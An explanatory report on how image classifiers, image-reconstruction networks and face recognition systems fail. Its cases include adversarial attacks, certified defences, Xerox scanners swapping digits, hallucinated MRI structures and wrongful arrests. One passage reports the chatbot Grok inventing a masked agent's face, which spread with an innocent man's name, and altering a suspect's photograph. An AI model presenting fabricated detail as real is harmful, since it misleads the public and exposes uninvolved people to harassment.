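A model that stays accurate under one kind of change to its input can still fail under another. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports on three CIFAR-10 models trained to resist small changes to every pixel. They classified 85% to 92% of unaltered images correctly, but only 23% to 25% when attackers could change ten pixels in each image by any amount.

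The scores can also fall when someone invents a better attack. Four published defences on the early leaderboard had a robust accuracy below 2% under its standard attacks. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a new attack that changes only a few pixels succeeded in 455 CIFAR-10 tests where an earlier one failed, but failed in 263 where the earlier one succeeded, so neither attack finds the true worst case in every test.

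### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published the standard version in 2019. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original picture hardly affects the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot change the answer when a large majority of them agree.

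If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least *p*, which must be above one half, the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input numbers. Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 99%, *R* is 0.58 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2.7 brightness steps without changing the answer.

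The certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong. The certificate itself also has a small chance of being invalid, because the software estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies. More noise can extend the guaranteed radius, but it makes the pictures harder to classify. Each answer may require running the network thousands of times.

A related method protects against changes to a few pixels. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) classifies many copies of a picture, each showing only a random selection of its pixels, and takes a vote. If each copy shows 150 of a CIFAR-10 picture's 1,024 pixels, four altered pixels can affect only about 47% of the copies, so a class that wins 98% of the votes would keep at least 51%. With this setting, the method was 85.2% accurate and the median guarantee covered four pixels, which is far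 too few to cover a sticker on a stop sign.

### How much does this matter in practice?

Few documented accidents or crimes have involved such attacks. The National Academies' main examples, road signs and medical scans, are research demonstrations. An attacker usually has simpler options. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down, and a dishonest doctor can enter a more expensive billing code. This is a good reason not to treat every vulnerable image classifier as an emergency.

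This argument is weaker for systems whose opponents can try again. Finlayson and colleagues trace adversarial examples back at least to spam filters, which senders tried to evade by misspelling words or adding harmless ones. They also describe some billing fraud as an attack on payment software, since providers look for combinations of codes that bring in more money. Surveillance systems face similar opponents, and researchers have fooled face recognition systems with patterned glasses frames. These methods are often simple, but attackers still adapt to the system, as they would in a more sophisticated attack.

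Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how a system will perform when someone is trying to make it fail. A filter that catches 99% of last month's spam may catch far less next month if senders find a message that gets through and send it a million times. The filter's operator has to keep collecting new examples and retraining the filter, and has to limit how easily outsiders can test messages against it.

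Adversarial training makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many inputs attackers alter. Suppose the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked picture wrong, as the ordinary network on RobustBench did. The most robust model would then make fewer errors overall only if attackers altered more than about 7% of the pictures. This threshold is lower if an error caused by an attacker does more harm than an ordinary one. A hospital that analyses its own scans may have almost no attacked inputs, and the lost accuracy would mean more wrong diagnoses for its patients. An insurer that pays claims based on submitted pictures has more reason to accept the loss, but checking each picture against the imaging device's stored fingerprint may protect it better and would not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

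## Can image processing change what a picture shows?

Some processing uses only what the camera recorded. Cropping removes the edges of a picture and leaves the other pixels alone, and raising the contrast spreads the recorded brightness values further apart by a fixed rule. Other processing has to fill in values that the sensor never recorded or that an earlier step discarded. Examples include lossy compression (which discards data to make a file smaller), noise removal, super-resolution (enlarging a picture and adding detail) and reconstructing a medical scan from few measurements.

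Traditional enlargement adds pixels by computing each one from the recorded pixels nearby with a published formula, so the result is blurry and anyone can reproduce it. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* contrasts this with generative tools, which add detail based on patterns in their training pictures.

### Many originals fit the same data

Mathematicians call the task of recovering an original from incomplete or noisy data an inverse problem. If *x* is the original, *f* is what the camera, scanner or compression software does to it, and *e* is noise, the remaining data are

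$$y = f(x) + e$$

Suppose software halves the width and height of a picture by averaging each block of four pixels. A block with a left column of 0 (black) and a right column of 200 (light grey) becomes a single pixel of 100. So do its mirror image and a block whose pixels are all 100. Software that enlarges the picture again has to pick one of these blocks, and it can base that choice only on its built-in assumptions or its training data.

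If the two striped blocks are equally common and plain grey never occurs, an answer of plain grey is wrong by 100 at every pixel, a squared error of 10,000. Picking one of the striped blocks gives no error half the time and an error of 200 the other half, so the squared error averages 20,000. The striped answer looks more realistic, but its average squared error is twice as large. No method can escape the ambiguity altogether. If two originals *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> both fit the data, any answer *x̂* is wrong by at least half the difference between them in one of the two cases:

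$$\max\bigl(\|\hat{x}-x_1\|,\ \|\hat{x}-x_2\|\bigr) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, use bounds of this kind to estimate how much invented or lost detail is unavoidable for a given input, whatever the model. They also trained networks to enlarge small pictures of handwritten digits, leaving 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. A network trained without noise still restored those digits accurately, because each small picture fitted only one original. A network trained to allow for heavy noise turned a 4 into a clean 9. When they shrank the 9 to the input's size, it matched the input to within the noise, so comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake.

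### The Xerox scanners that swapped digits

Software can change what a picture shows even without a learned model. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel describes using a Xerox WorkCentre in July 2013 to scan a construction plan that gave the floor area of every room. In the scan, one room was labelled about 22 square metres, while a much larger room next to it was labelled 14. The wrong digits were sharp and neatly printed. One WorkCentre model made the same errors every time, and another made different ones in each of three runs. In a table of costs, a 65 had become an 85, which somebody noticed only because the numbers in such tables usually go up.

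Kriesel had switched off text recognition, so the machines should have been storing a plain picture of the page. But to save space, they cut the page into small patches and grouped the ones that looked alike. They then stored one patch from each group and pasted it wherever a member of the group had been. This works well for a page with hundreds of nearly identical letters "e". But at 200 dots per inch, a digit in 7-point type is only about 14 pixels tall, and a 6 differs from an 8 mainly in a small gap. If the software grouped a 6 with the 8s, it replaced the 6 with a perfectly formed 8.

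The file format, JBIG2, also allows a lossless version of this method, which stores the differences between each original patch and its replacement. Xerox's machines apparently did not store these differences. A page with a 65 and a page with an 85 could therefore produce the same file, and nobody could tell from the file which number was on the paper. Kriesel argues that such scans are worthless as legal proof even where no digit changed, though he calls his legal assessment amateurish.

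Kriesel reported the fault to Xerox on 25 July. The support staff had never heard of it, but they reproduced it on their own machines. A week later, still without a solution, he made the fault public. On 6 August a Xerox vice president told him that the company knew the "normal" compression setting could swap characters, and that the roughly 300-page manual mentioned it. Xerox said that machines on their factory settings were safe. HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* includes a correction from the company saying that users would have to change two settings to get the error, and that ordinary photocopying was unaffected.

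The claim about the settings was wrong. By 9 August Kriesel had produced swapped digits with the recommended compression and a finer resolution than the factory setting. On 12 August Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could alter numbers in all three compression modes. Ten days later it released the first patches, which removed the pattern matching entirely. The bug affected hundreds of thousands of machines, and Xerox had no central list of customers, so it is unclear how many machines got the patch. In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

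A blurred 6 would have done less harm, because a reader who can't make out a digit goes back to the paper.

### Faster MRI scans

Filling in missing data can make magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) faster. The scanner measures the spatial frequencies of a slice of the body, from broad shapes to fine detail, one line at a time, and a computer turns the measurements into an image. Measuring a quarter of the lines takes about a quarter of the time, which means shorter waits, less discomfort and less blur from patients moving. Older methods fill in the missing data by combining signals from several receiver coils or by assuming that the image has a simple mathematical structure. Learned methods use networks trained on pairs of complete and incomplete scans.

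In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six neural networks that reconstruct medical images, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT), which builds images from X-rays. They first searched for tiny changes to the input that would alter the output most, as attackers do with classifiers. An invisible change made one MRI network produce false structures that a doctor would find hard to dismiss. They then added playing-card symbols and letters to the images as stand-ins for small tumours. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost these details completely, while one of the MRI networks preserved them, though its training data contained none. Three of the networks also produced worse images when given more measurements than they had been trained with.

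Older methods based on simple structure stayed stable under the same tiny changes, so the missing measurements alone can't explain the failures. But Antun and colleagues had searched for the worst case, and they acknowledged that such errors might be rare. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) finds the same weakness in networks that include a model of the scanner's physics, and concludes that ordinary noise could easily trigger it. A worst-case search is weak evidence for that conclusion, because random noise of the same size as a worst-case change does little harm to classifiers.

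The 2020 fastMRI competition is more informative about ordinary scans, because nobody tampered with the input. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that eight teams reconstructed brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the data. Six radiologists then compared the finalists' images with the complete scans. With a quarter of the data, they often saw little difference between the finalists in how well the images showed the disease. With an eighth, fine detail was smeared, and several radiologists said that none of the images would be acceptable.

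Some networks added false structures to the images. One produced a blood vessel that wasn't there, possibly because of nearby surgical staples, and another produced a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Others made an abnormality look like something normal, such as a vessel or one of the brain's grooves. This may be the more dangerous error, because it gives a radiologist no reason to look again.

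### What an image score misses

The images with invented anatomy still had high structural similarity (SSIM) scores. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in two images, and identical images score 1. Because it averages the results over the whole image, it can miss an error in one small spot. It was still useful for ranking methods in the competition, where the finalist with the highest score also got the radiologists' best rating in 16 of 18 cases.

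Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated how little a small error counts in another common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{(\text{largest possible pixel value})^2}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

Mai and colleagues calculated that, under their assumptions, erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, the volume of a cube with sides just under 5 mm, would change the score of a whole brain scan by about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a 0.7% rise in the mean squared error. They also reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both an image score and a radiologist's assessment of the same data. They counted from titles, abstracts and index terms, so the true number may be higher. None of the named datasets in these studies covered acute stroke or bleeding. The review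 gives no estimate of how often scanners in hospitals erase a lesion.

Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration have proposed a test that looks at small areas instead. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare each patch of a reconstructed image with the same patch of a complete scan. Their software measures how well the two patches agree at each level of detail. Coarse shapes nearly always agree and the finest detail is mostly noise, so the software looks between these extremes and flags a patch if agreement breaks down at too coarse a level. Experts set the threshold using known examples. In one CT image that a network had enlarged fourfold, a single loop of bowel had become two. A reader could confirm this only by comparing the image with the original. The test requires the same comparison, so a regulator can use it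 to assess a product, but a radiologist can't use it on a patient who has had only the fast scan.

Iagaru and colleagues looked for details that an eightfold-accelerated scan cannot show. They pasted a cyst into a brain image in a form that barely affected the measurements, and the network's output was nearly the same with and without it. A larger mass clearly changed the measurements, so a method whose output must match them could not add such a mass falsely. For simplicity, they simulated a scanner with one receiver coil, but real scanners have several, which supply more information.

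### Results in patients

Good evidence supports the benefit of moderately faster scanning for some examinations. In *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols* (Foti, Spoto and colleagues, 2025), 88 patients each had a standard scan, one in half the time and one in a quarter of the time, all on the same day. Four radiologists read the fast scans without knowing the standard result.

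| Finding | Recall, half the time | Recall, a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow swelling (24 patients) | 100% | 100% |
| Torn shoulder tendons (58 tears) | 98–100% | 95–98% |
| Torn cartilage rim (9 patients) | 100% | 89–100% |

False positives were rare on both fast scans. Nine cartilage tears are too few to establish a high recall. Two of the four radiologists had also set the reference diagnoses from the standard scans, which may have helped them. Even so, halving the scan time barely changed the diagnoses in this study. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (Lyo, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same time saving for routine neuroradiology examinations, though good image quality is weaker evidence than matching diagnoses.

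A 2026 clinical comparison by Hakim and colleagues, which Iagaru and colleagues quote, tested the commercial product Deep Resolve Boost on accelerated head scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artifacts (flaws in the image), and the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were less clearly outlined. Most artifacts will not look like disease, but in two patients, bright spots in the temporal lobes could have passed for lesions. Other images from the same examination showed no lesions there.

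Radiologists usually have several kinds of image of the same area, and a false spot created by reconstruction is less likely to appear in all of them. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) also suggests giving radiologists a map of where the reconstruction is uncertain, since such errors may never disappear entirely.

### Enhanced pictures as evidence

Unlike hospitals, which can scan a patient again, investigators often have only one poor recording. In 2021 a man shot five people outside a Seattle bar, killing three, and a bystander filmed about ten seconds of it on a phone. At the trial of Joshua Puloka, the defence offered a version of the video that its expert had sharpened with Topaz Video AI, a commercial tool. According to Resch, this expert was a filmmaker with no forensic training who did not know what data the tool was trained on or whether it was generative. The prosecution's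 analyst testified that the new version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original and that the tool had added and removed information.

Traditional enlargement by the same factor would also make 15 of every 16 pixels new, but another analyst could recompute each of them from the recording. On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts admit a new technique only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it, and McCullough took that community to be forensic video analysts, who did not accept this one. He also wrote that the enhanced version "does not show with integrity what actually happened". Bloomberg Law reports that he feared "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about the software. The jury saw the original recording and convicted Puloka. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but Resch knew of no published US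 decision that had reached the opposite conclusion.

Outside court, such pictures can spread without anyone checking them. In January 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes how users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the agent's mask in a frame from a video. The frame contained no information about the covered part of the face, so Grok made that part up and returned a clear, complete face. The picture circulated with the name Steve Grove, and angry messages reached at least two men of that name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Neither had any connection with the shooting. NPR and others identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. It is unclear whether the picture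 led to the wrong name, but the invented face appeared to support it. Police who ran such a picture through a face recognition search would get a list of people who resemble the invented face.

In September 2025, users asked Grok to improve FBI photographs of a shooting suspect. PolitiFact found that Grok had replaced the flag and eagle on the man's shirt with a white patch of random shapes and had changed the shape of his sunglasses. A sheriff's office in Utah shared one of the enhanced pictures as a "much clearer image of the suspect", then later edited the post to say that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. The FBI's blurrier photographs were more useful for finding the man because they showed the shirt he had worn.

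## Why do accurate face recognition systems lead to wrongful arrests?

US police have arrested at least 15 people since 2019 because of mistaken face recognition results, according to an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) count cited in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine by March 2026. Over the same years, the best software became almost perfect at matching good photographs. Accurate software can still lead to wrongful arrests because it only measures how alike two faces are. It will find the closest lookalike in a database even if the culprit isn't in it, and its results don't show whether the person in a picture committed a crime.

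### Verification, live matching and retrospective search

Verification compares one face with one photograph, as a phone or a passport gate does. If it wrongly rejects someone, that person can usually try again.

Live recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. When a similarity score reaches the threshold, the software alerts nearby officers, who can stop the person and check their identity.

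Police run a retrospective search after a crime, using a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, a doorbell camera or social media. The software compares it with a large collection of photographs of known people. UK police make about 25,000 such searches a month in a national database of roughly 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The person whose photograph comes up is not there to answer questions and may live hundreds of miles away.

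### A search without a threshold always returns someone

In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from around the world, describes two ways to run a search. Investigators can get only the candidates who score above a threshold, or they can set the threshold to zero and get a fixed number of candidates for a person to review. They have good reason to prefer the second way, because a poor picture of the right person may score low, and a reviewer can still spot that person eighth on the list.

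A search that lists the closest matches in a database always returns someone, so if the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. If half the people the police look for are in the database, even a search that ranks faces perfectly will put an innocent person first half the time.

A threshold helps, but a large database makes false matches more likely at any given threshold. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match and the database holds *N* photographs, the chance of at least one false match is

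$$1-(1-f)^N$$

With *f* at one in 10 million, this is 1.8% for 180,000 photographs and 85% for 19 million. The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match. In practice, a photograph of a young man is much more likely to falsely match other young men than other people.

### The UK laboratory test

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm used by the national database and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It placed one custody-style photograph of each of 401 volunteers among about 180,000 real custody photographs, then searched with 3,513 other pictures of the same people. Most of the volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and the rest were police cadets. The right person came first in 3,510 searches and second in two, and the software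 could not process the picture in the remaining search.

The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had left out of the database. The false positive rate is the share of these searches that return anyone above the threshold, and recall is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
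| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

At 0.8, the average combines very different rates for different groups. The false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. It was 9.9% for Black women but 0.4% for Black men. Only 60 Black women took part, so their true rate could be from about 5% to 15%, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. At 0.7, the rate was 72% for Black women and 15% for white women.

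At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false matches for any group, but recall was 98% for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. With a strict threshold, the groups therefore differ in missed matches instead of false ones, which is clearly better for an innocent person in the database.

False matches harm people whose photographs are in the database, and the people wrongly matched tend to share the sex and ethnicity of the person the police are looking for. The laboratory estimated who would wrongly be ranked first if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, white men would be 29% of those wrongly ranked first, compared with about 69% of arrests, and Black women would be 9%, compared with about 1% of arrests.

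These rates probably understate the problem in real searches. The test pictures were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while many security camera pictures are blurred or taken from above. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database. If 1% of its photographs show Black women, that is 190,000 possible lookalikes, compared with about 30,000 in the test.

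### Police raised the threshold, then lowered it again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs received the laboratory's findings of bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the test. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold, which made the differences between groups much smaller. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500.

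Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change within about a month. In its documents, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The two percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were real. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. A drop of three quarters suggests that many of the earlier candidates were false, that pictures from real cases score much lower than laboratory pictures, or both. If picture quality was the main cause, the forces' complaint was reasonable, because the threshold was removing real leads.

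The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that at this threshold, over 99% of searches return the right person when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the system reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 and below, so police are probably using a threshold at which false positive rates differ widely between groups.

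### The inspectorate's report

A low threshold is easier to defend if officers check every candidate before acting. The Home Office says trained operators and investigators must compare the faces themselves and then look for other evidence. It asked the police inspectorate to examine how this works in practice, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026.

Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers did not know this. Experienced investigators generally understood it better than new ones. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily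 on the software and took inappropriate action.

Police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. LBC reports that, of the 43 forces in England and Wales, two had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none.

The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but this is weak reassurance because so few forces complete their audits. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, says that retrospective face recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

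HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* calls retrospective search a valuable and proportionate tool when police use it appropriately. It also notes that searching a database can benefit privacy, because police then have less need to publish a suspect's picture in the media. Its 16 recommendations include clearer national standards and better training for investigators.

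### Newer software

The database runs version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, while the current version is 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update that its upgrades have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

The Home Office has chosen a replacement from another company, Idemia, and plans to make it available to police in 2027. On the same pictures, the new algorithm put the right person first in all 3,513 searches, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Across a wide range of thresholds, it made no false positive or false negative errors for any group. This is a real improvement on the old algorithm, but the lack of errors means the test was too easy to show how the new one will do on bad pictures, which may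 need a different threshold. If police again lower the threshold to get more leads, false positives will return. At a setting with a 5% false positive rate overall, the rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for people over 41.

NIST's larger tests also show how good the leading software has become. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says it came first in NIST's latest test of searches for mugshots among 12 million people. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, then had ten algorithms search it using other pictures of him. They ranked the portrait as the top match for a picture taken in full profile ten years later, and failed on only a few very poor pictures.

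Grother concludes that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new picture is unaltered and reasonably good. He adds caveats for twins, covered faces and differences between groups. Police often can't meet these conditions, and they don't know in advance whether the culprit is in the database.

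A bad picture can also cause a false match. Grother shows that two different people can get a high similarity score when one of the pictures is only 32 by 24 pixels. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots taken with an attendant present.

Error rates also still differ between groups in some current software. In an example from Grother, a verification algorithm run at one fixed threshold wrongly matched two men aged 20 to 35 in about one in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland, and in about one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana.

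### One live deployment, two error rates

London's Metropolitan Police used live face recognition in 2024–25 with a threshold of 0.6. Its algorithm was different from Cognitec's, so their scores are not comparable. POST reports 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, and a false positive rate of 0.0003%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face scanned | 10 out of about 3.3 million | 1 in 330,000 |
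| False alerts per alert | 10 out of 2,077 | 1 in 208 |

The two rates differ by a factor of about 1,600. The first is the chance that someone walking past the camera is wrongly flagged. The second is the chance that someone the software has flagged is not on the watchlist, which is what an officer needs to know after an alert. Both are low, so the deployment did far better than the school weapons scanners, whose alerts were nearly all false. About one face in 1,600 led to a correct alert, and false alerts were far rarer.

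Neither rate measures how many wanted people walked past undetected. False alerts can harm people even when they don't lead to an arrest. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says officers detained him for 30 minutes after a false match while he proved who he was.

### Jalil Richardson

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he met in a grocery store parking lot. He later learned the car was stolen and reported it to the sheriff's office. Investigators ran a face recognition search on footage from the parking lot, and the software returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match", Reason reports.

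A similarity score of 85% is easy to mistake for an 85% chance that the two pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on the size of the database, the quality of the picture and whether the seller was in the database. Several people in a large database could score 85%, and at most one of them would be the seller.

Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles away, and his time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. The only other investigative step Reason identified was a photo line-up shown to the witness and his brother. Police arrested Richardson in North Carolina, and he spent 33 days in jail there and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

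A line-up adds little evidence if face recognition software chose the suspect. The ACLU makes this argument in a lawsuit for Robert Dillon, whom police arrested over an attempted child abduction in Jacksonville Beach although he lived 300 miles away. The software looks for people who resemble the culprit, so a false match will resemble the culprit too. Police then fill the rest of the line-up with people who resemble the suspect, but not necessarily the culprit. An honest witness with a fairly good memory may well pick the suspect. The sheriff's office replied that face recognition is one tool among many and that it is wrong to assume it was the deciding factor.

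The value of a line-up depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one:

$$\text{new odds of guilt} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{picked} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{picked} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect out of a line-up 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through a phone number, an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the others in the line-up do, and witnesses might pick him 10% of the time. Being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by six, which raises an even chance of guilt to 86%. If software found the suspect by searching millions of faces, an innocent suspect is likely to resemble the culprit, and witnesses might pick him 40% of the time. Being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises an even chance to 60%.

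Adding a second witness or having an officer compare the two photographs doesn't solve this, because the same resemblance can mislead them too. Time cards are independent evidence because they don't depend on what Richardson looked like.

### Angela Lipps

In spring 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake documents to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the fake IDs through Clearview AI's software. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, the software returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away.

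The lead reached the Fargo police. Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, later said that his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance pictures. The detectives so thought the software had matched Lipps to the woman at the counter, when it had only matched her to the photograph on a fake ID. As Zibolski pointed out, someone who uses a fake ID is not necessarily the person pictured on it.

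A Fargo detective obtained a warrant, and armed officers arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee, partly because of unrelated probation violations, before she was moved to North Dakota. Her lawyer then produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. She had lost her home and car by the time she left jail on Christmas Eve.

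Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026, and the court has not yet ruled. According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, she alleges that the West Fargo investigator had the same lead and did not seek a warrant. If that is true, two departments had the same search result and only one sought her arrest. Fargo police have since stopped using leads from West Fargo's system and added oversight.

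Better software would not prevent every arrest of this kind. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes another Jacksonville case, in which a sex offender contacted an undercover officer on a dating app using photographs from another man's Facebook page. Police ran the photographs through face recognition software and arrested the man in them. The software had identified him correctly, but he had nothing to do with the crime.

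### The case for police use

Face recognition helps police solve serious crimes. In South Wales, police arrested Craig Walters within 48 hours after he attacked a woman he had followed off a bus. They had run a face recognition search using footage from security cameras, including those on the bus. He was jailed for life in 2021. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2023) also cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone took about fourteen days without the technology and typically minutes with it. The Metropolitan Police's live face recognition alerts in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests.

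The overall benefit is harder to establish. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood says that face recognition has taken thousands of dangerous criminals off the streets, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live recognition. The inspectorate found that forces make more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year but generally could not show that these had improved their performance. Even when face recognition leads to an arrest, police might have found the person without it.

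Defenders of the technology argue that wrongful arrests come from police breaking their own rules. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw out an officer who brought him a face recognition hit as the only grounds for an arrest. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's shared face database says results are never "matches" and require independent investigation. West Fargo and North Dakota also have policies against relying on a result alone.

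This argument is right about the cause of most of these arrests, since calling an employer or checking bank records could have prevented several of them. But each of these places had the rule, and it did not stop the arrests. Experiments on how people treat a machine's suggestions help explain why. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concludes that the technology is too dangerous for police to use at all. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, would accept retrospective search under limits like those for DNA and fingerprints. The UK government plans a new law and an independent regulator that could pause deployments.

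## How do perception errors cause crashes, and how much evidence would show that a car sees well enough?

A driverless car acts on its detections without anyone checking them first, whereas a detective can check a face match before making an arrest. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres a second, so its software has to turn sensor readings into steering and braking many times a second. Engineers call the chain of programs that does this the driving stack.

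One of the best-documented stacks ran on a modified Volvo that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, while Uber was testing it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the system in its *Vehicle Automation Report*. The car's three main kinds of sensor were cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras record colour and can read traffic lights, but they need light and measure distance only indirectly. Radar times the echo of radio waves, which gives distance and speed even in fog or darkness but only a coarse outline. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses, which gives a precise three-dimensional shape. The car's single lidar sat on the roof and reached more than 100 metres in every direction, while the radars reached up to 180 metres in a narrow beam.

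The software starts with object detection, and Uber's sorted objects into four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other". Tracking then links each object to its positions in earlier frames, which gives its speed and direction. Prediction estimates where the object will go next. The National Academies point out that this requires knowledge of social conventions as well as physics, since a cyclist in a lane usually keeps to the lane. Finally, planning picks a path and speed that keep the car away from all the predicted paths.

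Each step uses only the output of the step before it. If the tracker has no speed for a pedestrian, the planner treats the pedestrian as standing still.

### Flickering labels

It takes time to measure an object's speed. If each measured position is off by about 20 centimetres, two positions taken a tenth of a second apart give a speed that is typically wrong by 2.8 metres per second, about twice walking pace. If the positions are a full second apart, the typical error falls to 0.28 metres per second, which is small enough to tell a person crossing the road from a person waiting at the kerb. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 5.6 metres in four seconds, more than the width of a lane.

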